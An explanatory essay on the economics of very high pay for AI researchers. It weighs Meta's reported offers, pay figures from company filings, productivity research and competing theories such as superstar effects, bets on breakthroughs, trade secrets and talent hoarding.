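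OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, denied this, telling employees that only a few senior people could get that much. Two Chinese accounts attribute similar replies to a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone. According to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), Stone said that a small number of leaders would receive $100 million in total pay. According to 宁明亮Seerning's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), he denied that anyone got a $100 million signing bonus and said that the sum combined several kinds of pay.

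Both sides accept that Meta would pay a few people around $100 million. They disagree about how many people could get it and whether it was a signing bonus, which matters a great deal to someone who might leave after a year. Neither side was neutral, since OpenAI was losing staff to Meta, and Meta had thousands of other employees who might ask for more. According to 宁明亮Seerning, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also confirmed that Meta was making such offers and called them cheap compared with the value the companies were creating.

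The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts it at up to $1.5 billion, assuming the highest possible bonuses and an excellent share price. Tulloch turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount. Later articles often leave out his refusal. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, writes that Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If this means Tulloch, it confuses the offer he declined with the one he accepted.

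### Pay in company accounts

Company accounts are more reliable than leaks, but they give averages for all employees, not the pay of individual researchers. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). In such a small group, a few large awards can raise the average a lot. If five people had cost £30 million each, for instance, the other 105 would have averaged about £1 million.

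Anthropic's figures cover far more people. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public. Kabir reports from an updated prospectus that employees cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 each per month. This implies around 5,300 employees at an average cost of about $1.3 million a year each. Adjusted for inflation, that average is roughly half of what an AI researcher in industry had to earn in 2021 to be in the top 1 percent.

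These averages can also differ from what employees receive. Companies normally record a share award at its value when they grant it, so an employee whose shares then triple in price gains much more than the accounts show. That gain can vanish if the price falls, and before Anthropic's offering employees had no public market where they could sell.

Reported pay is much lower outside the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that elite specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) a year. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports salaries of up to 90,000 shekels a month, or about 1.1 million shekels a year, plus stock options.

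Chinese companies also pay new PhD graduates well. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* quotes a start-up founder as saying that graduates of the best laboratories get packages of several million yuan. The article equates this with "millions of US dollars", but 3 million yuan is a little over $400,000. A recruiter cited by 宁明亮Seerning says the most sought-after graduates get 8 or 9 million yuan, but no company has confirmed this figure.

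The table separates the documented figures from the reported ones and converts totals into yearly averages where possible.

| Figure | Period | Average per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the top 1% of US industry researchers | 2021 | $1.94 million (2015 dollars) | Documented: official earnings records |
| Average employee, OpenAI's UK arm | 2025 | £2.3 million | Documented: company accounts |
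| Average employee, Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $1.3 million | Documented: securities filing |
| Top specialists in China, 20 million yuan | One year | Nearly $3 million | Press report |
| Ruoming Pang, $200 million | Several years | $50 million if over four years | Press report |
| Matt Deitke, $250 million | Four years | $62.5 million | Press report |
| Meta's largest packages, up to $300 million | Four years | Up to $75 million | Press report |
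| Meta signing bonuses, $100 million | Paid on joining | Not applicable | Altman's claim, which Meta denies |
| Andrew Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion | Several years | Unknown | Press report of an offer he declined |

Deitke's reported offer, averaged per year, is nearly 50 times what Anthropic spends on an average employee. The two companies differ, and many of Anthropic's employees aren't researchers, so this only roughly indicates the gap between a star and a colleague. Still, the gap is far wider than any in the official records up to 2021.

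### What became of the people Meta hired

Several of the best-known hires left within about a year. Jiahui Yu, whom Meta recruited from OpenAI, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after a year and two months to start a company. According to 智东西, he was probably one of the people offered $100 million, but it gives no evidence of his actual pay. It also reports that Pang had left. Tulloch followed in September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant.

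A researcher who leaves early can lose most of a reported package if it vests gradually. Someone who leaves after 14 months of a four-year package that vests evenly receives 29 percent of it, or about $58 million of $200 million. A large payment on signing would raise that share, but Meta has not disclosed the terms for Yu, Pang or Tulloch.

Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, still ran TBD Lab, the centre of Meta's AI strategy, when Tulloch left. Meta was also still hiring, and in August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz from OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Metz had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Tulloch and others, and had returned to OpenAI earlier that year. Another co-founder, Barret Zoph, left OpenAI for Google, also in August.

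Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Those totals count everyone equally, so they don't show whether Meta replaced weaker researchers with stronger ones.

According to the same source, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, and its researchers' median time at the company is 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain the short median, so it doesn't necessarily mean turnover is rapid. If a staff of 100 grows to 250 over a year, with steady hiring and no departures, 60 percent of them will have been there less than a year and the median will be about 0.8 years.

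Meta's new teams have produced several AI models. In April 2026, Yu's team released Muse Spark, a reasoning model that works with text and images, followed by models that generate images and video. In September, Meta launched a Muse agent that can send emails and shop online for its users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported. 凤凰网科技 describes Meta's recent models as competitive.

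It is much harder to say what any one of these researchers added. Meta also had enormous computing power, an existing research staff and billions of users to offer the product to. The researchers' marginal product is the difference between Muse and the version Meta would have built with the next-best people it could hire, which nobody can observe. The departures reduce what Meta gains from the hires, but they don't show that the hires were a mistake. A researcher who helps finish a model a few months sooner may be worth a great deal to Meta even if she then leaves.

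### Do elite graduates make firms more productive?

Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, studied many firms, so their results don't rely on one company's success. They began with about 2,000 of the most influential AI scientists, roughly the top 0.2 percent in each of ten subfields by a citation-based measure. They then identified about 22,000 people in the United States whom these scientists had supervised as graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Using LinkedIn profiles and similar data, they traced where these people went to work and matched the employers to the financial accounts of US-listed companies.

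They then estimated how a firm's value added, meaning its sales minus the cost of what it buys in, varies with the number of elite graduates it has hired:

log(value added) = α × log(capital) + γ × log(employees) + δ × log(elite graduates) + other factors

The other factors include research spending, lasting differences between firms, and anything that affected all firms in a given year. δ is the percentage by which value added rises when a firm has 1 percent more elite graduates. The estimate is 0.28 before adjusting for capital, employees and research spending, and 0.10 after, so much of the raw relationship exists because growing firms hire more of everyone.

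The abstract says that firms hiring elite graduates become 8–13 percent more productive. The estimates are for a firm that doubles the number of such graduates it has, though the abstract could be read as giving the gain from hiring any at all. The body of the paper gives 6.2–13 percent per doubling, from values of δ between 0.062 and 0.13. Those percentages are also too high. Doubling multiplies productivity by 2 to the power of δ, which is only 1.094 when δ is 0.13, so the correct range is about 4–9 percent.

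Baviskar and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.086 in information services and 0.13 in manufacturing, although they describe the effect as particularly large in information services. The relationship is positive in both sectors, and it remains when they compare productivity with the number of graduates a firm had one or two years earlier. They contrast this with earlier work by Babina and colleagues, who studied AI workers more generally and found no significant effect on productivity.

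If the estimates measured cause and effect, a firm with $1 billion in value added and ten elite graduates would gain nearly $10 million a year by hiring an eleventh, with δ at 0.10. Few new graduates earn close to that. It seems more likely that the estimate partly reflects something else than that ordinary companies pay these graduates so much less than they add. A company that expects to grow, or that has just brought in better managers, may hire more AI graduates and also become more productive for other reasons. Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

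Their best causal evidence comes from patents. They compared firms that filed a first AI patent with similar firms that had filed none, and found that productivity rose after the patent. Firms with more elite graduates also obtain more AI patents, which suggests one way the graduates might raise productivity, but they did not use this test to compare firms before and after hiring such graduates.

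Most of these graduates work outside the companies known for superstar pay. About 21 percent of those in industry were at the largest technology firms in 2023, up from about 10 percent in 2010. This is compatible with the move toward large firms in the Census data, because those data count any firm with 1,000 employees as large, including a bank or a hospital chain. The productivity estimates leave out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed on a stock market. The estimates also count every elite graduate equally, so they can't show whether a researcher who costs $60 million a year adds more than one who costs $1 million.

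## Do AI laboratories pay for known talent or for a chance of a breakthrough?

Nobody has measured how much individual AI researchers contribute, so explanations of the pay gap rest mostly on theory and on remarks by the people who make the offers. The fullest is Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, which applies Rosen's theory to AI laboratories. The economist Luis Garicano, whom Ho thanks for inspiring the essay, had already made much the same argument.

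Ho argues that pay could differ enormously even if the best-paid researchers were only "a tiny bit better" than an average postdoc (a junior university researcher on a short contract). He thinks AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one person's contribution can reach all of them. Laboratories also have too little computing power to test every idea, so hiring more people doesn't make up for weaker judgement. Garicano adds that AI assistants let an expert do far more than before.

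### A billion users

A large market multiplies the value of everyone's work, so a researcher, like the singer in Rosen's example, can charge only for how much better she is than the next-best person.

If a year of a slightly better researcher's work is worth one cent more to each of a billion users, the difference is worth $10 million. If two companies compete for her, she could earn nearly that much on top of ordinary pay.

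In practice she would earn less. Many users pay nothing, so the company collects only part of the value. Rivals may also match her improvement. If they do after three months, the extra cent a year is worth only $2.5 million.

The argument also works with computing power in place of users. Ng (2025) points out in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that Meta planned to spend $66–72 billion that year on data centres and other capital. He argues that spending a few billion dollars more on salaries would not be irrational if it meant that Meta used the hardware well. When Ng led an AI team, he built spreadsheets to work out how to divide its budget between people and chips. According to The Information, Zuckerberg called researchers' pay "quite small" compared with the investment in data centres.

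That comparison shows only that Meta can afford the salaries. They are justified only if the researchers make the hardware more productive. If Meta spent $7 billion a year on experiments and one researcher's judgement made that spending 1 percent more productive, she would be worth $70 million a year, slightly more per year than Matt Deitke was reportedly offered. This is the assignment model with the computing budget in place of firm size. Nobody outside Meta knows whether any one researcher achieves even a 1 percent improvement.

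### When more people can't replace a better one

Computing power seems to limit AI research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the work would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. If the same relationship held at every scale, doubling the computing power would speed up the work by about 62 percent.

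Adding people may help much less. A rough estimate in a forum thread started by notfnofn implies that AI research would have to lose 14 of every 15 researchers before progress halved. At that rate, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 19 percent. Both figures are guesses, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* argues instead that chips have become more abundant and talent is now the bottleneck. If so, researchers in general should earn more, but the case for paying a few of them extraordinary sums gets weaker, because a laboratory with spare chips can give those chips to more people.

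Ho illustrates his argument with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers hardly helps, because they all get the same two insights.

Three insights instead of two is a 50 percent difference, which is not small. If an insight is worth $1 billion, the superstar adds $1 billion more than the others. Someone only 1 percent better than the others would average 2.02 insights and add $20 million more. That is still a lot of money, so the argument holds even for a small difference, but only if a single insight is worth about $1 billion.

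The example also assumes that very good researchers all notice the same things. If each instead had an independent one in five chance of spotting the insight in any given experiment, two of them looking at the same ten results would find 3.6 insights on average, more than the superstar's three.

If the superstar's skill lies in choosing which experiments to run, Ho's conclusion holds even when researchers think differently. Two very good researchers who share the ten places choose five experiments each. One in five experiments yields an insight, so the laboratory still gets two insights, and a hundred such researchers would produce no more. Garicano makes the same point about the footballer Lionel Messi in his interview with Epoch AI. A team has eleven places, so no number of ordinary players can replace him.

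Ho writes mostly about choosing experiments, so he seems to have this in mind. But it also means that a second superstar adds nothing once the first has filled all ten places. Zuckerberg, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, has said that he wants the smallest group who can "fit the whole thing in their head". Freethink puts the team that built GPT-4 at around 200 people, which is small for a technology company but too large for one person to have made every important choice.

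### Near-equals and the apple tree

In Rosen's market for recordings, one equally good rival eliminates a star's rent. Ma (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* that OpenAI's chief executive thinks star AI researchers have many such rivals. Altman said OpenAI could probably find "many thousands" of people able to make the key discoveries, and that tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide might be capable of the work. He added that some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names".

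Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly complained that if Zuckerberg throws a dart and hits your name, you shouldn't earn ten times more than "the guy next to you who's just as skilled" (Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*).

If Altman and Amodei are right, Rosen's theory can't explain the offers. But both had an interest in saying that Meta's targets were replaceable, since Meta was trying to hire their staff. Their remarks are also consistent with Terviö's explanation, in which talented people are common but proven ones are rare. Trying out a newcomer on a large experiment uses expensive computing time that the newcomer can't pay for. The few people whom laboratories have already tried could then earn a large premium for known talent, even if thousands of untested people are just as talented.

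Ho concedes in a footnote that superstars would earn less if there were many of them. He refers to a model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which they built to measure what AI agents contribute to research, not to explain pay. Discoveries are apples on a tree, and each unit of human effort finds a fixed share of the apples that remain. AI agents pick apples too, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

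λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which humans and agents find apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only humans can reach.

Without agents, the value of one more researcher falls quickly under the formula. Suppose there are 100 apples worth $10 million each, and every researcher finds a fifth of what is left. The first finds $200 million worth, the tenth about $27 million worth, and the twentieth about $2.9 million worth. Together the twenty find apples worth nearly $990 million. But they are all equally good, so losing any one of them would cost the laboratory only $2.9 million, and none of them can earn more than that.

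Cunningham and Shetty assume that all humans have the same reach. To add a star, suppose there are ten more apples so high that only one of the twenty researchers can reach them. She also finds a fifth of these, worth $20 million, so her marginal product is about eight times that of a colleague. If a second researcher could reach as high, each would add $16 million worth of high apples. With ten such researchers, each would add $2.7 million.

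Near-equals therefore reduce the premium gradually in this example, while in Rosen's market for recordings a single one removes it. A second star is still useful here because researchers search independently and often find different things. Cunningham and Shetty note that real researchers can direct their attention, and that scarce computing power may also hold back progress. An extra star would be worth more than in this example if researchers divided the tree among themselves, and less if they had to share ten slots for experiments.

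### Experts with AI assistants

In the same interview with Epoch AI, Garicano says that a very good AI programmer who directs many AI systems can have "enormous leverage". However, in his conference slides *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), he predicts that experts will gain in only one of four situations.

| | AI has basic knowledge | AI has expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI works alone | Top experts gain and junior staff lose jobs | Most experts lose jobs too |
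| AI assists a person | Novices improve and experts gain little | Novices nearly catch up with experts |

In September 2025, Garicano judged that most AI had only basic knowledge. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so the right-hand column is now more relevant. He also expects fewer people to collect superstar gains as AI does more on its own. Ho predicts that top researchers' earnings will keep growing as research comes to mean managing "an army of Claudes". Both predictions could hold for a time if fewer people each earn more.

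AI agents can also widen the pay gap without making anyone more valuable. Cunningham and Shetty describe an early 2026 experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small language model. Over two days, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, cutting training time by around 11 percent. Karpathy called the gains real but not ground-breaking. On a similar task, Muon, a single new method devised by people, had cut training time by 21 percent.

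If agents pick all 100 of the lower apples in the earlier example, ordinary researchers add nothing, while the star still adds $20 million from the higher apples. Her pay rises sharply relative to theirs, though she is worth slightly less than before. For her own value to rise, agents would have to help her reach higher or search faster, which is not part of the apple-picking model.

AI agents probably explain little of the pay that Meta offered in the summer of 2025. Even in March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent could add the equivalent of only a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. However, Meta may have expected agents to improve during a four-year contract.

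### Paying for the next breakthrough

Altman described the offers differently, as a bet. Asked what the most sought-after researchers know that others don't, he replied, "The bet, the hope is they know how to discover the remaining ideas", meaning the ideas still needed for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Ma quotes no further argument from him. The rest of the case for this view is an inference from the hiring theories of Lazear, Terviö and others, and economists have not tested it on AI researchers' pay.

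Other people in the industry also describe research output as uncertain. Zuckerberg said he sets his top researchers no deadlines because "you don't know how long the thing is going to take" (Fortune (2025)). Wei, an AI researcher, writes in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. He considers job interviews especially useless in this field because they penalize small gaps in knowledge and miss exceptional strengths.

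If seminal works are that rare, it is hard to predict from even a good record who will produce the next one. Suppose 5 percent of researchers are strong and produce one every three years on average, while the rest produce one every thirty years. Over four years, about a quarter of the strong researchers will produce nothing seminal, and about an eighth of the ordinary ones will produce at least one seminal work. Because ordinary researchers are far more common, fewer than a quarter of the people with a recent success are strong.

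If an employer knows only that a researcher has had a recent success, it should expect about twice as many seminal works from them as from an average researcher. That might justify twice the pay, but not a hundred times. So a bet based on one visible success can't explain the largest offers, unless the employer has other reasons to believe in the researcher.

A laboratory hiring from a rival also has trouble telling who was responsible for a success. Say twenty people built a successful model. One of them had the decisive idea and has a 50% chance of having another idea worth $400 million, so that person is worth $200 million. The other nineteen each have a 1% chance of having such an idea, so each is worth $4 million. An outsider who can't tell them apart should pay at most the average, $13.8 million, for any one of them.

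Even that is too much to offer if the current employer knows who had the idea, because it will match any offer to that person and the outsider will hire only people worth $4 million. According to Burleigh, Altman said in 2025 that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. His claim fits this example, but he would have been unlikely to admit losing them.

An outside company has a better chance if the current employer refuses to match its offers. Anthropic assigns each employee a level and doesn't negotiate over it, and Amodei refused to make exceptions when Meta tried to recruit its staff. He said that many employees turned Meta down anyway. According to Burleigh, 80 percent of the people Anthropic had hired over the previous two years were still there, compared with 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic's employees may have stayed because they believed in the company's mission, as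 Amodei thinks, or because they expected their shares to rise. Either way, they were paid less than other companies would have given them.

*Tech Philosophy and AI Opportunity*, an article on the business site Stratechery, disputes the idea that employers are guessing. It argues that AI researchers' output is "somewhat measurable" and that the work is the same at every company bidding for them, which gives the best researchers unusual bargaining power. Outsiders can measure how good a model is, but it is harder to measure what each of its builders contributed. Star analysts on Wall Street also did worse after changing banks, even though their work had seemed the same at every bank.

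A laboratory could still reasonably outbid a researcher's current employer if the researcher would achieve more with the laboratory's resources. Zuckerberg suggested to The Information that Meta could offer more computing power per researcher than its rivals. If the person who had the decisive idea could run twice as many experiments at Meta, it would make sense for Meta to pay more than OpenAI. A company might also pay extra for the option to keep the people who succeed. But several of Meta's best-known hires left within about a year, so Meta seems to have had little ability to retain them.

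### Secrets, teams and rivals

Ho mentions that top researchers carry trade secrets, such as the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Ng agrees that a company hiring a key employee may learn about a competitor's technology. Learning that a rival's $50 million experiment failed could save a company $50 million.

Once one person has shared that result, however, the next hire from the same team can't sell it again. The information also loses value as the technology moves on, and it is worth as much from a mediocre researcher as from a brilliant one. Paying for such information is a poor explanation for two of the largest reported packages, because Ruoming Pang came from Apple, whose AI efforts were struggling, and Deitke came from a start-up rather than a leading laboratory.

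Some top researchers are also managers, and a good manager makes many other people more productive. If 100 researchers each produce $5 million of value a year, a manager who makes them 5 percent more productive adds $25 million a year. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the company was hiring for a few leadership roles and that "those people do command a premium" (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). Pang, who had led Apple's team, fits this description.

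However, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that researchers ask for as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible, according to The Decoder. This doesn't contradict the earlier remark, because a researcher can lead a project without formally managing many people. But it would be odd to pay researchers so much for management skills and then give them so few people to manage.

A company may also hire people to keep them away from rivals. In a race against a single rival for a large prize, this can double what an engineer is worth. Ho compares the AI race to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models firms that have strategic reasons to hoard talent, and predicts that hoarding makes hiring and firing more volatile as the economy expands and contracts.

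There is little evidence that AI companies hoard researchers. In a paper, Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies sometimes keep top researchers idle so that rivals can't hire them. *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, an article from the law-and-economics research centre ICLE, objects that their data show only that a group of software firms kept more of their skilled employees after the US Supreme Court weakened the firms' patent protection. The idle researchers and the harm to rivals come from the assumptions in Wu and Qian's model.

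ICLE mentions reports of AI scientists on garden leave, meaning their employers paid them to do nothing for a year before they could join a rival. Garden leave delays the rival but also protects secrets, so it doesn't show which motive matters more. The people Meta hired, by contrast, built and launched new models.

Large offers can hurt rivals even when researchers refuse them. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis put Meta's typical offer at $200 million over four years, a hundred times what the recruits' peers earned. It claimed that Zuckerberg was crushing competitors by raising their cost per employee. OpenAI did raise its staff's pay. If 1,000 people at rival companies each got a raise of $1 million a year, the offers would cost those companies $1 billion a year. Meta might welcome this side effect, but it would be a risky reason to make an offer, because the researcher might accept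 and Meta would then have to pay.

### The charge of a lone-genius myth

The laboratories may be overestimating how much one person matters. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that the salaries rest on the legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly has ten times the impact of a colleague. They cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. Their examples of collective achievements include the detection of gravitational waves and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They conclude that strong institutions are a better investment than "betting on any single individual".

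Teams can be important without their members being interchangeable. A film needs hundreds of people, but replacing its star can cost the studio millions. Larger teams may have more impact partly because promising projects attract more money and people. The sudden deaths of eminent life scientists cut their collaborators' output by 5 to 8 percent, which is better evidence of what one person adds.

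The charge is more convincing as a warning that companies may overpay the one person who gets public credit for a team's work. Ho allows for this in another footnote, saying that laboratories might be "poorly calibrated" about how much researcher quality matters.

Pacheco-Torgal (2026) replies to Sanders and Schneier that outsized salaries may be rational when a single breakthrough can redirect billions of dollars of investment. That is true if the highly paid person makes the breakthrough more likely, which is the point in dispute. Sanders and Schneier also judge the salaries by whether they speed up science, but a company might pay them to reach the market three months before its rivals, even if that hardly matters to science.

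Sanders and Schneier also mention that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20 percent less than companies that don't. Secrecy alone might therefore raise pay by about a quarter, far too little to explain a tenfold gap.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they imply about pay, output and contracts. The last row shows what is known so far.

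| Explanation | Pay before and after a visible success | Output after hiring | Form of contract | Effect of near-equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known talent (superstar effect) | Already high before; changes little after | Steadily better than the next-best person's | Ordinary salary and shares are enough | Premium shrinks or vanishes |
| Chance of a breakthrough | Rises sharply after | Many failures and a few very large successes | Gradual vesting, with an option to end the contract | Premium shrinks only if employers can identify the rivals |
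| Trade secrets | Peaks soon after a success at the old employer, then fades | Quick gain, then ordinary results | Large payment on joining | Premium vanishes once someone else shares the secret |
| Leading a team | Rises on promotion | Whole team improves | Pay tied to the team's results | Premium shrinks if others can lead as well |
| Denying staff to rivals | Rises when a rival shows interest | May be nothing | Payment for staying, or garden leave | Premium vanishes because rivals can hire someone else |
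| Lone-genius myth | Rises too far after | Disappointing for the price | Large guaranteed sum | Premium persists |
| **Observed so far** | Several large offers went to people with visible successes; no systematic comparison of before and after | Meta's new teams released models; individual contributions unknown | Press reports of multi-year packages, bonuses and garden leave; few full terms known | Offers stayed high while Altman and Amodei said equals were common; nobody has counted them |

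The contracts reported so far are weak evidence on this question, because almost any employer would spread a large sum over several years, whether it was rewarding known talent, betting on a breakthrough or keeping someone from a rival. Comparing pay before and after a success would be more informative. If laboratories already know who is talented, one more success should hardly change their offers, but if they are betting on a breakthrough, offers should rise sharply once a researcher starts to succeed.

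The explanation may also differ from person to person. Pang had a long record and had led a large company's work on AI models, so Meta could have been paying for known talent or leadership. Deitke was young and had a short record, so his offer looks more like a bet.

### Would copying a top researcher speed up research?

The reason for high pay also affects forecasts of AI progress. Some people expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one more quickly. If top researchers earn a hundred times as much as average ones because they are a hundred times as good, software that matched them might speed up research far more than software that matched the average. Ho warns that pay is not good evidence of such a large difference in quality, because the superstar effect can produce a hundredfold pay gap from a much smaller one. But he doubts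 that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on pay as evidence.

His warning holds if laboratories are paying for a small, known advantage. In his example, a laboratory that replaced its very good researchers with copies of the superstar would get three insights instead of two, making research 1.5 times as fast however large the pay gap. More copies would add nothing if the laboratory could still run only ten experiments.

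Another of Ho's footnotes weakens this conclusion. He suggests that if good research requires many skills that multiply together, pay would be heavy-tailed, as the superstar effect predicts. But in Shockley's version of that idea, researchers' output itself differs greatly, and someone who produces 25 times as much as an average researcher would be well worth copying.

If laboratories are paying for a chance of a breakthrough, high pay only sometimes means that copying a researcher would greatly speed up research. Suppose one researcher earns a hundred times as much as another because her projects are a hundred times as likely to succeed. Copies of her working on different projects would then produce about a hundred times as many breakthroughs as the same number of copies of the other, so pay would be a good guide to their output. But if she earns that much because she slightly improves a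 company's chance of winning a huge prize, copying her might speed up research very little.

Copying researchers would also change the bet. A hundred copies of an untested researcher would all be equally talented, so a laboratory could quickly learn how good the researcher is by giving each copy a different project. It could then keep copying the best people it had tried. Proven talent would no longer be scarce, and the part of top pay that exists because too few people are tried would disappear.

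The warning applies most where pay has little to do with research ability. A laboratory that copied its own researcher would learn no new secrets and take no one away from a rival. If her reputation rested on her colleagues' work, the copies would be no better than average. A copied team leader might be more useful, since each copy could direct its own group of AI agents, but the gain would come from management rather than better ideas.

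Differences in pay can also understate differences in quality. Anthropic's fixed levels keep its best people's pay below what rivals would offer, and a researcher with only one serious bidder may be paid little of the value she adds. The hundredfold gap in Ho's essay is between superstars and average postdocs, who work in universities with far less money and computing power. He estimates that superstars earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at the leading laboratories, who are the people copies of a superstar would replace.
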